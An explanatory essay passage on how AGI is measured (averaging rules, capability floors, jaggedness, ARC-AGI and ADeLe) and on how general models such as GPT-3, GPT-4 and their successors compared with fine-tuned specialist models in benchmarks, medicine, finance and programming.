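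GPT-5 earned its 3% for speed by reading, writing and calculating quickly, and it scored zero on the other seven speed tests. Several of those involve images, sounds or a mouse pointer, which GPT-5 handled slowly, so the low mark doesn't mean that it was slow at thinking. The standard is higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. *A Definition of AGI* explains that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which many graduates have not done.

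Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%.

The low marks also seem to conflict with what people were already doing with GPT-5 in 2025. Hendrycks and his co-authors explain this with "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one. A programmer whose model can't remember a project from day to day may paste the entire code into every prompt, using working memory in place of long-term storage. A model that tends to invent facts can use a search engine to look facts up. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that these workarounds create a "brittle illusion of general capability". Very long prompts, for instance, are expensive, and they are inadequate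 when a task requires weeks of accumulated context.

People use workarounds too, such as looking up a statute, and a lawyer isn't considered less capable for doing so. A user who only needs the right answer has no reason to care which ability produced it. The distinction matters when a workaround is likely to fail on longer work, because two systems that perform equally well on a task that takes an afternoon may perform very differently on one that takes a month.

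### Averages and bottlenecks

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. They warn that a system with a total score of 90% but a zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. But the total is a plain average, so full marks for mathematics make up for a zero for memory storage.

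Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and proposes a family of averages with an adjustable strictness:

AGI_p = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n )^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores on the n abilities, and p controls how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which lowers the result further when scores are uneven, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. A system with scores of 90 and 10 gets 50 from the ordinary average, 30 from the geometric mean, 18 from the harmonic mean and 10 in the limit at minus infinity. Fourati's measure is the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

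| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, a point above the total in the profile.)

The 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so GPT-5's should be exactly 0%. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. One thousandth would have given about 31%, and one billionth about 8%. No test of memory could distinguish between these three values, so the result reflects the choice of substitute rather than GPT-5's abilities. Fourati's combined measure has the same problem to a lesser degree.

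Most of the gap between the lenient and strict averaging rules comes from GPT-5's zero on long-term memory storage. Fourati simulates a future model that is identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on that ability. On the published profile, this change raises the ordinary average by only three points, to 60%, while the geometric mean rises to 54% and the harmonic mean to 49%.

Fourati also argues that the stricter measure agrees better with hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that its Pro version scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on the BIG-Bench Extra Hard benchmark. This is very weak support because it covers only two models, each on a different test. Percentages from different tests aren't comparable, and someone who chose an easier test could make the ordinary average look right.

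The case for strictness depends on whether the weak ability really limits the others. Fourati cites evidence that in people, working memory limits reasoning. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing despite scoring zero for long-term storage. The same gap would hold back a model that had to manage a client's affairs for six months. Because a zero limits performance in some jobs but not others, no single value of p can be right for all of them.

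Strict rules also give odd results for people. A deaf historian might score zero for auditory processing, which would make their overall score 0% under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the weakest-ability rule. Nobody would conclude that the historian lacks general intelligence. Fourati limits the argument to "essential" faculties, which is reasonable, but someone has to decide which faculties are essential before using the formula.

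Scores under the strict rules also depend on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning combines good marks for deduction and planning with a zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within that ability, the score falls to 19% with the original weights and to 5% without them. Auditory processing falls from 60% to almost nothing because GPT-5 could transcribe speech but not judge rhythm or music. Fourati concludes that even 24% is too generous. Another reading is that any person or model will score zero on something if the list of abilities is long enough.

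### Levels of AGI and the capability floor

Researchers can also rate a system by the share of people it outperforms, rather than by adding up its marks. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, sorts systems into a grid by performance and by whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
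| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so the grid compares a translation program with translators rather than with people who speak only one language. The grid also separates breadth from quality, unlike the ladder from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence.

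A model with uneven abilities is hard to place at a single level. The 2023 paper requires a general system to reach a level on most cognitive tasks. It allows the system to be much better on some tasks, and the word "most" leaves room for it to be much worse on a few. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues described the level of AGI as a floor under all of a system's abilities, some of which can be far higher. This is stricter because one weak ability is enough to lower the system's level. A model at the 90th percentile on 19 tasks and the 10th on the twentieth would be an expert under the 2023 rule but below competent under the 2026 one.

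The floor is one of two numbers they recommend. The other is their jaggedness index J, the spread of a model's results in human standard deviations:

J = √( Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

where zᵢ is the capped result on task i, z̄ is the average of those results, and N is the number of tasks. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 in the mathematics competition, where the contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so z = (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. It solved 41% of the visual puzzles, against a human average of 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so z = −1.02.

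With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the results, which for the older model is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's results were 2.29 and 0.47, which gives (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro was less jagged because it gained 1.49 on the puzzles and only 0.30 in mathematics.

Mathematics had little room for improvement, though. A perfect score in the competition is 2.50 standard deviations above the contestants' average, and a perfect score on the puzzles is 1.57 above the human average, so a model that made no mistakes on either would still have a J of 0.47. Part of J therefore comes from the tests' maximum scores, and a fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is larger than it looks because it should be compared with 0.47 rather than zero.

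The cap of 3 standard deviations has the opposite effect. It makes no difference in the Gemini example, because no result is that extreme. But a model that was 4 standard deviations above the human average on one task and 12 above it on another would get 3 for both and a J of 0. As models pass the human range on more tasks, the index will tend towards zero even if their abilities are becoming more uneven. This is acceptable for someone who wants to know where a model is worse than people, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how specialised the model is.

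J also doesn't show whether a model has a serious weakness or an impressive strength. Results of −3 and 0 give a J of 1.5, and so do results of 0 and 3, but the floor is −3 for the first model and 0 for the second. In the Gemini example, the floor rose from −1.02 to 0.47, or from about the bottom 16% of people to slightly above average.

Morris and colleagues conclude that jaggedness does not make the concept of AGI obsolete, provided that AGI is defined by a model's floor, the level of its weakest abilities. They expect a model whose floor stays at the "emerging" level to have limited effects on society even if it has remarkable strengths, because most work needs at least some memory and planning. A model with a higher floor and the right combination of strengths could transform an industry well before it reached the expert level in every ability. They present no data to test these hypotheses.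 Recent mathematics is a possible counterexample to the first, since a system can find an important proof without being able to do most other jobs.

A floor is also harder to measure than an average. Suppose a model's true level is 70 on each of ten abilities, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of the ten scores will be close to 70, but the lowest will typically be about 62, because it is the score with the most negative error. With 100 abilities, the lowest will typically be about 57. A tester who reports the minimum without allowing for this will find a weakness in a model that has none.

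### People and models on the same four scales

Averages, levels and floors all start from a list of abilities that someone has chosen. In September 2026, an extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index instead derived the abilities from test scores, and it included people's scores as well as models'. The original index ranks models on a single dimension. A single dimension can't rank people and models together correctly on both abstract puzzles and graduate-level science questions, because most people do almost perfectly on the puzzles and hardly better than chance on the science questions, while many models do the reverse.

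The extended version gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄:

expected score = c + (1 − c) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The value c is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The a's are the weights of the four abilities on that benchmark, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the original index. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts. This version predicted withheld scores far better than a version with one ability.

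The four abilities have no labels in advance, so their names come from the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Scale | Where the best models stood in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group of people |
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Above the average person, below experts |
| Long computer tasks ("agentic capabilities") | About level with a skilled generalist |
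| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on recent models |

The best models have a large lead over human experts on science tests. On one set of chemistry questions, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 81% and the best model 95%, while skilled people from outside the field scored 22%, which is below chance. These scores do not show that models are better scientists than people are, because the tests reward recall across an entire discipline, and a chemist needs to know only a small part of chemistry to do excellent research.

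The other positions are less secure. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the fitting procedure at first produced two different sets of abilities. They converged on one set only after the analysis also assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different positions, though the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles in those runs.

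The formula also adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one, as in an average. In a rival version, a benchmark needs all of its abilities at once, but the fitting procedure could not reach a stable answer for it. A compromise between the two predicted results less well than the additive formula. This is weak evidence that strong abilities compensate for weak ones on the benchmarks in the table, but it can't settle the dispute about bottlenecks because 94% of the table's cells are empty.

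### A weakness that closed

Abstract puzzles were long the standard example of something easy for people and hard for AI. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series around his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these two versions as tests of "passive" fluid intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player must explore, work out how the game works and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it.

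Models did badly on each version of ARC-AGI when it came out, then improved quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, Gemini rose from 41% to 75% in one generation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 and the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25%. Contest entries have to run offline on modest hardware, so larger models alone don't explain the improvement. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on a free Chinese language model that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 with four graphics cards and twelve hours.

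This change was fast partly because ARC Prize designs each new version of its test to capture what it calls the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which almost guarantees a low score at launch. A low score shows that at least one human ability was still missing, but not how many were. Once a test is famous, developers also work on it directly. Frieder attributes the contest results to many separate design and training choices rather than any single advance, which suggests that at least some of the improvement is specific to the puzzles.

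#### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a profile can depend on the test conditions. A model plays the games through a harness, which is software that shows it the current state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model pass notes to itself from one request to the next but discards the rest of its reasoning. A second harness uses OpenAI's features to keep that reasoning, and compresses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested Astra with both, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

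| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model therefore scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same games. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, the company was puzzled that Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on simple games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long records tripled its score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

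OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with a score of 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, drew attention to the lower score. Constantin's title goes too far, because the harness used for the higher score contains no solutions to the games and only lets the model remember what it was thinking. Human players do that too, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison with people. The lower score is useful for comparing models from different companies, since all of them can use the standard harness. ARC Prize, which now publishes both scores, also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

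The gap between the two columns also illustrates a bottleneck. Astra could solve nearly everything with its reasoning intact, but lost more than a third of its score without it, even at maximum effort. A tester who saw only the standard result might have concluded that Astra was poor at exploration or planning, when its main problem was losing track of its own reasoning.

Astra also did well on efficiency, which ARC Prize had expected to remain a human advantage. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline was the median number of moves among those who finished each level. This baseline is demanding because it leaves out people who gave up. At maximum effort with its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The move count measures only how much experience of a game the player needs,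 not how much text the model had read beforehand.

ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI, and said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove it either. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He was impressed that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of how each game worked, but he expects "loads of problems" on open-ended real-world tasks and thinks the key question is how robust the new ability is.

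He and ARC Prize are right that passing a test of one ability can't establish the rest. While models failed the puzzles, critics could fairly use them as evidence against AGI, because a system that can't learn a simple game lacks something most people have. Now that models pass, anyone who still denies that Astra is general has to point to a different weakness.

### Whether human tests carry over to models

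Mitchell's warning that models can break the assumptions behind a human test applies to every test in this section. A vocabulary test, for example, measures general ability well in people partly because they have come across roughly similar numbers of words, so someone who knows more words has usually learned more from each encounter. A language model has read billions of pages, so its large vocabulary is evidence of its training data rather than of quick learning.

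The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory has a related problem. Psychologists derived its abilities from the ways people differ, which have stayed fairly stable for as long as anyone has measured them. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, points out that AI lacks this stability because each year's models differ from the last. The abilities that separate people may not separate models, and the next generation of models may differ from one another in new ways.

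Contamination makes the problem worse, because a model may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. *A Definition of AGI* advises testers to rephrase questions and to use different tests of the same ability, and it specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions so that they can. This helps against memorised answers but not with the vocabulary problem, where the model does have the knowledge and testers draw the wrong conclusion from it.

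The best way to answer these objections is to check whether the scores predict which new questions a model will get right. If a scale that experts wrote with human abilities in mind has no meaning for models, it should be useless for this. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper in *Nature* with a method called ADeLe, and the ADeLe Team has summarised the results.

ADeLe describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales, which include attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. A written guide for each scale describes its levels of difficulty. The researchers first rate every test question on all 18 scales. A question might need very little knowledge of physics but a long chain of logical steps. They then give the questions to a model and plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale. The levels at which its success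 rate drops make up the model's capability profile. The researchers also train a program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether that model will answer it correctly.

Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 models. They measured accuracy as the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from tasks new to the program. On the new tasks, results ranged from 0.73 for a very small Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o.

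This is good evidence that scales built on human abilities can describe something real about models. Using many scales also fits the idea of jaggedness better than using a single score, because the ADeLe Team reports that many scales predict substantially better than one. The results also help with old arguments about whether AI can "really" reason. On these scales, each model can reason only up to a certain level of difficulty, and the same is true of people.

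The same ratings cast doubt on whether ordinary benchmarks measure what they are meant to. For 14 of them, the researchers compared the intended abilities with those the questions required. The best match was 40%, for a benchmark of university science problems called SciBench. Nine had a match of zero, including sets of questions from the SAT and the LSAT, the American entrance exams for college and law school. A profile made from benchmarks like these would list a model's scores under the wrong abilities.

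The predictions support only limited conclusions. The researchers first released the study in March 2025, so the models were old by late 2026. The tasks were test questions, not projects that take days. Success at prediction also does not show that the 18 scales are the true components of a model's intelligence, because several quite different lists might predict about equally well. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as someone then checks which of them predict a given model's results. Google DeepMind published another list of abilities in March 2026, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has one on which experts assign the levels by judgement.

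That finding weakens the claim that AGI must consist of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, but the ten scores could still be useful. They could pass the same kind of test as ADeLe if a model's separate scores for memory, reasoning and the other abilities predicted its performance on tasks outside the battery better than its total score did.

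## GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 against fine-tuned specialist models

Unlike tests built on human abilities, which describe a model at one moment, the historical record shows how models changed. If general intelligence is what grows from one generation of models to the next, general models should eventually overtake systems trained for a single task. Many people believe this happened between 2019 and 2023, as OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

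### What "gave way" can mean

The strongest version of the claim is that a general model with no training on a task beats a smaller model fine-tuned on it. A fair test fine-tunes only the smaller model on thousands of examples, then gives both models the same questions.

A weaker claim is that the best specialist is a general model with some fine-tuning. Language researchers had largely accepted this before GPT-3. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from general text before being fine-tuned for specific tasks, and many of the specialists that OpenAI compared its models with were trained in a similar way.

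People also use the phrase when one chatbot product replaces a translation service and a grammar checker. Such replacements depend on price and convenience as much as on scores. A company could sensibly replace twenty specialist models with one general model that is slightly worse than each of them, so sales figures can't show which model was better at a given task.

### GPT-2 (2019)

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion adjustable settings. They thought the AI systems of the time were "narrow experts" because developers trained each one on a single task. A system that does many tasks has to model

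p(output | input, task)

which is the probability of an output given both the input and the task. Ordinary language can state the task as well as the input, and web pages already contain demonstrations, such as an English remark followed by its French translation. A network that predicts such pages well enough should therefore learn to translate, although nobody set it that task. Radford and colleagues collected about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had recommended, trained GPT-2 to predict the next word, and tested it zero-shot.

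GPT-2 set records on seven of eight tests of text prediction. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the record for perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between) fell from 99.8 to 8.6. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose makers had shuffled the sentences and so destroyed any longer structure. GPT-2's perplexity there was 42.2, against 21.8 for the best specialist. Beating specialists on the other seven tests shows that GPT-2 could handle new kinds of text, but predicting text was what it had been trained to do. Its results on most other tasks were much weaker.

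| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1) | 55 | 89 for people, with a fine-tuned BERT system close behind |
| News summaries (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences, 31.6 for the first three, 32.8 for the best specialist |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | Slightly more for word-by-word substitution |
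| Factual questions | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that search documents |

(F1, ROUGE and BLEU all measure how closely an answer matches a reference text.)

On the passage questions, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. Its summaries scored 6.4 points higher when the prompt ended with "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", so it had learned what the label means. But copying the first three sentences of each article would have produced far better summaries. Radford and colleagues themselves judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice. Outside text prediction, its one record was on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. GPT-2 chose the reading to which it assigned the higher probability and got 70.7% right, 7 points above the previous best.

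### GPT-3 (2020)

OpenAI kept the same basic approach for GPT-3 and made the network more than a hundred times larger. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the company tested it on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that researchers had chosen to be hard for fine-tuned models. GPT-3's prompt included 32 worked examples of each task. The company compared it with BERT-Large, which had been trained on 125,000 examples, and with the best fine-tuned system of the time.

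| SuperGLUE task | GPT-3 | BERT-Large | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB: is the writer committed to a claim? | 63.8 | 79.7 | 95.4 |
| COPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
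| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC: questions with several right answers | 53.0 | 47.1 | 75.3 |
| ReCoRD: fill in a name missing from a news story | 90.7 | 71.7 | 92.9 |
| **Average** | **71.8** | **69.0** | **89.0** |

(For the three tasks with two scoring rules, the table gives the average of the two.)

GPT-3 beat BERT-Large by 2.8 points on average, a result people often cite as the moment when an untuned model overtook a tuned one. But it won only four of the eight tasks, and on WiC it did no better than chance with any of the several phrasings OpenAI tried. The lead also depends on the choice of tasks, shrinking to 0.1 points without COPA and growing to 6 without WiC. BERT-Large was already two years old and about 500 times smaller, and the best fine-tuned system beat GPT-3 on every task.

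Other tests gave equally mixed results. GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in one trivia set, compared with 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could look things up. On another set, GPT-3 got 29.9% and the same kind of system got 44.5%. On DROP, which requires arithmetic on facts in a passage, GPT-3 scored 36.5 and the best specialist scored 89.1. Still, GPT-3 could compete with some specialists, without any change to its weights, on a range of tasks that GPT-2 could barely attempt.

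#### Separating size from tuning

GPT-3 and BERT-Large differed in both their networks and their amount of task-specific training. Two other papers help separate the effects of these differences. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), researchers rewrote the SuperGLUE tasks as sentences with a blank to fill, then fine-tuned ALBERT, a small network, on just 32 labelled examples per task. ALBERT performed about as well as the full GPT-3 and scored 18 points higher on average than a similarly sized version of GPT-3. So a far smaller model could match GPT-3 with few task examples, provided that those examples changed its weights.

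*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) compares fine-tuning and prompting on the same network. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT with about 1.4 billion parameters, scored more than 20 points higher on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning than with examples in the prompt. That difference is larger than the 17-point gap between GPT-3 and the best specialist in 2020, so a fine-tuned GPT-3 might have closed much of the gap. This would have supported the weaker claim that general models are a useful starting point, but not the bolder claim that they no longer need tuning.

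### GPT-4 (2023)

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the strongest evidence that general models had caught up with specialist models. GPT-4 beat the best previous system on six of seven well-known benchmarks, even when systems trained for the specific benchmark were included. Four of the seven also appear in the GPT-3 paper, so readers can compare the progress of general and specialist models over three years.

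| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Best fine-tuned system, 2020 | GPT-4 | Best other system, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how does a situation continue?) | 79.3 | 85.6 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 77.7 | 84.6 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science) | 51.5 | 78.5 | 96.3 | 86.5 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.5 | 89.1 | 80.9 | 88.4 |

General models gained between 10 and 45 points, while the specialists' scores hardly changed on three of the four tests. On HellaSwag, the best specialist was the same system in both years. Progress may have stalled because researchers no longer thought it worth building specialists for these tests. GPT-4 did overtake the existing specialists, but that doesn't show how it would have done against one built with equal effort in 2023.

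The other three benchmarks are weaker evidence of how GPT-4 compares with specialists. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, against 75.2% for Flan-PaLM, a general model that Google had tuned on a large mixture of tasks. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, the runner-up used OpenAI's own GPT-3.5. On GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 beat a system tuned for the benchmark by 92.0% to 87.3%, but OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data. The best rival on WinoGrande was also a general model, PaLM, with a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4 therefore clearly beat fine-tuned specialists only on HellaSwag and the science questions, and it clearly lost on DROP.

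The general models' loss on DROP also may not be permanent. Their score more than doubled in three years, and at that rate GPT-4's successors would soon have passed the specialist. It would take controlled experiments to determine whether larger networks, better data or different training caused such gains.

### Medicine

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, November 2023) showed that GPT-4, with no change to its weights, could beat Google's Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned on medical material, had held the record. Specialist models had seemed likely to keep their lead in medicine because it requires so much expert knowledge.

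Their method, Medprompt, has three steps. For each exam question, a program finds the most similar questions in the benchmark's training set and puts them in the prompt as examples. Each example includes a chain of reasoning that GPT-4 wrote in advance, whereas Google had clinicians write theirs. GPT-4 then answers the question several times with the options in a different order, and its most common answer is used. On MedQA, GPT-4 with Medprompt made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model and was the first to exceed 90% accuracy. Nori and colleagues also set the record on the other eight medical benchmarks they tried. To avoid tailoring the prompts to the test, they set aside a fifth of the questions until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those.

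This result is good evidence that medical fine-tuning was unnecessary for a top exam score. It is weaker evidence that task-specific data was unnecessary, because Medprompt takes its examples from the benchmark's own training questions. Med-PaLM 2 also started from a different general model, so the comparison doesn't measure what medical tuning adds, and GPT-4 with the same tuning might have beaten both. A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt without any of these techniques.

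*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found GPT-4 competitive with human experts on exam questions but far behind the best specialist model at marking the names of diseases in a text, a task almost any medical student would find easier than the exam. GPT-4 scored 71.3 on the marking task, and the specialist model scored 90.0.

#### Two opposite results in 2026

Doctors can now choose between general chatbots and clinical products such as OpenEvidence, which uses the medical literature to answer questions. Two studies from June 2026 compared them and reached opposite conclusions.

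*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study in which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, compared OpenEvidence and a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 benchmark questions, graded by a panel of three AI models, and on 100 questions from real clinical practice, graded by 12 physicians.

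Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. Their main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% |
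| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% |

OpenEvidence also led on the quality of its sources, on completeness and on how easily a doctor could check the answer. However, OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. OpenEvidence still led among physicians who had no account with it, but by less. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

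The two studies most likely disagree because they drew their questions from different sources. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, while the NYU team took its clinical questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT. Each kind of tool did better on the questions that doctors had already chosen to ask it. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, for example, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

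Feng and colleagues also had AI models grade the same pairs of answers. The AI graders usually agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. This weakens the NYU study's results from AI graders, but not those from physicians. Neither study measured whether patients did better, and both predate GPT-6 Astra. Both compare finished products with different search tools and layouts, so they can help a hospital choose software, but they don't show whether medical training improves a model.

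### Finance

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on financial and general text. It clearly beat earlier models on financial tasks. GPT-4 came out the same month, and *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) found that it beat BloombergGPT on most of the tasks they shared, including judging the sentiment of financial news and answering questions that require arithmetic on company reports.

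The comparison, often described as a defeat for specialists, included two kinds of them. BloombergGPT specialised in a whole field, finance, while other, much smaller models specialised in one task. The smaller models still beat GPT-4 at sorting headlines and at picking out the names of people and organisations. GPT-4's weakness at marking disease names in medical text fits the same pattern. By 2023, training on one precise task still gave a specialist an advantage, but knowledge of a whole field no longer gave it much of one, because a large general model had been trained on most of the same material.

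### Programming

OpenAI put GPT-4 below the fifth percentile on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading contest for school students, the company built a specialist called o1-ioi. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave its general model o1 extra training on programming problems and then added a hand-designed selection procedure. The procedure split each problem into its scored parts and generated 10,000 programs for each part. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs, the limit for human contestants.

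The specialist scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. A later general model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It also had 50 submissions, but OpenAI chose them simply by taking the attempts on which o3 had reasoned longest. Without a hand-written procedure, o3 often wrote a slow but reliable program to check the answers of its faster one.

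| System | Codeforces rating | Better than |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% of competitors |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, no contest-specific procedure | 2724 | 99.8% |

Both sides of the argument can use these ratings. Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and the next general model, o3, scored another 510 points higher without the special procedure. But o3 had newer data and much more training by trial and error than o1, and OpenAI did not report a version of o3 with the old procedure added. The ratings therefore show that a new generalist beat an older specialist, but not whether it would beat a specialist of its own generation.

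#### Specialists again in 2026

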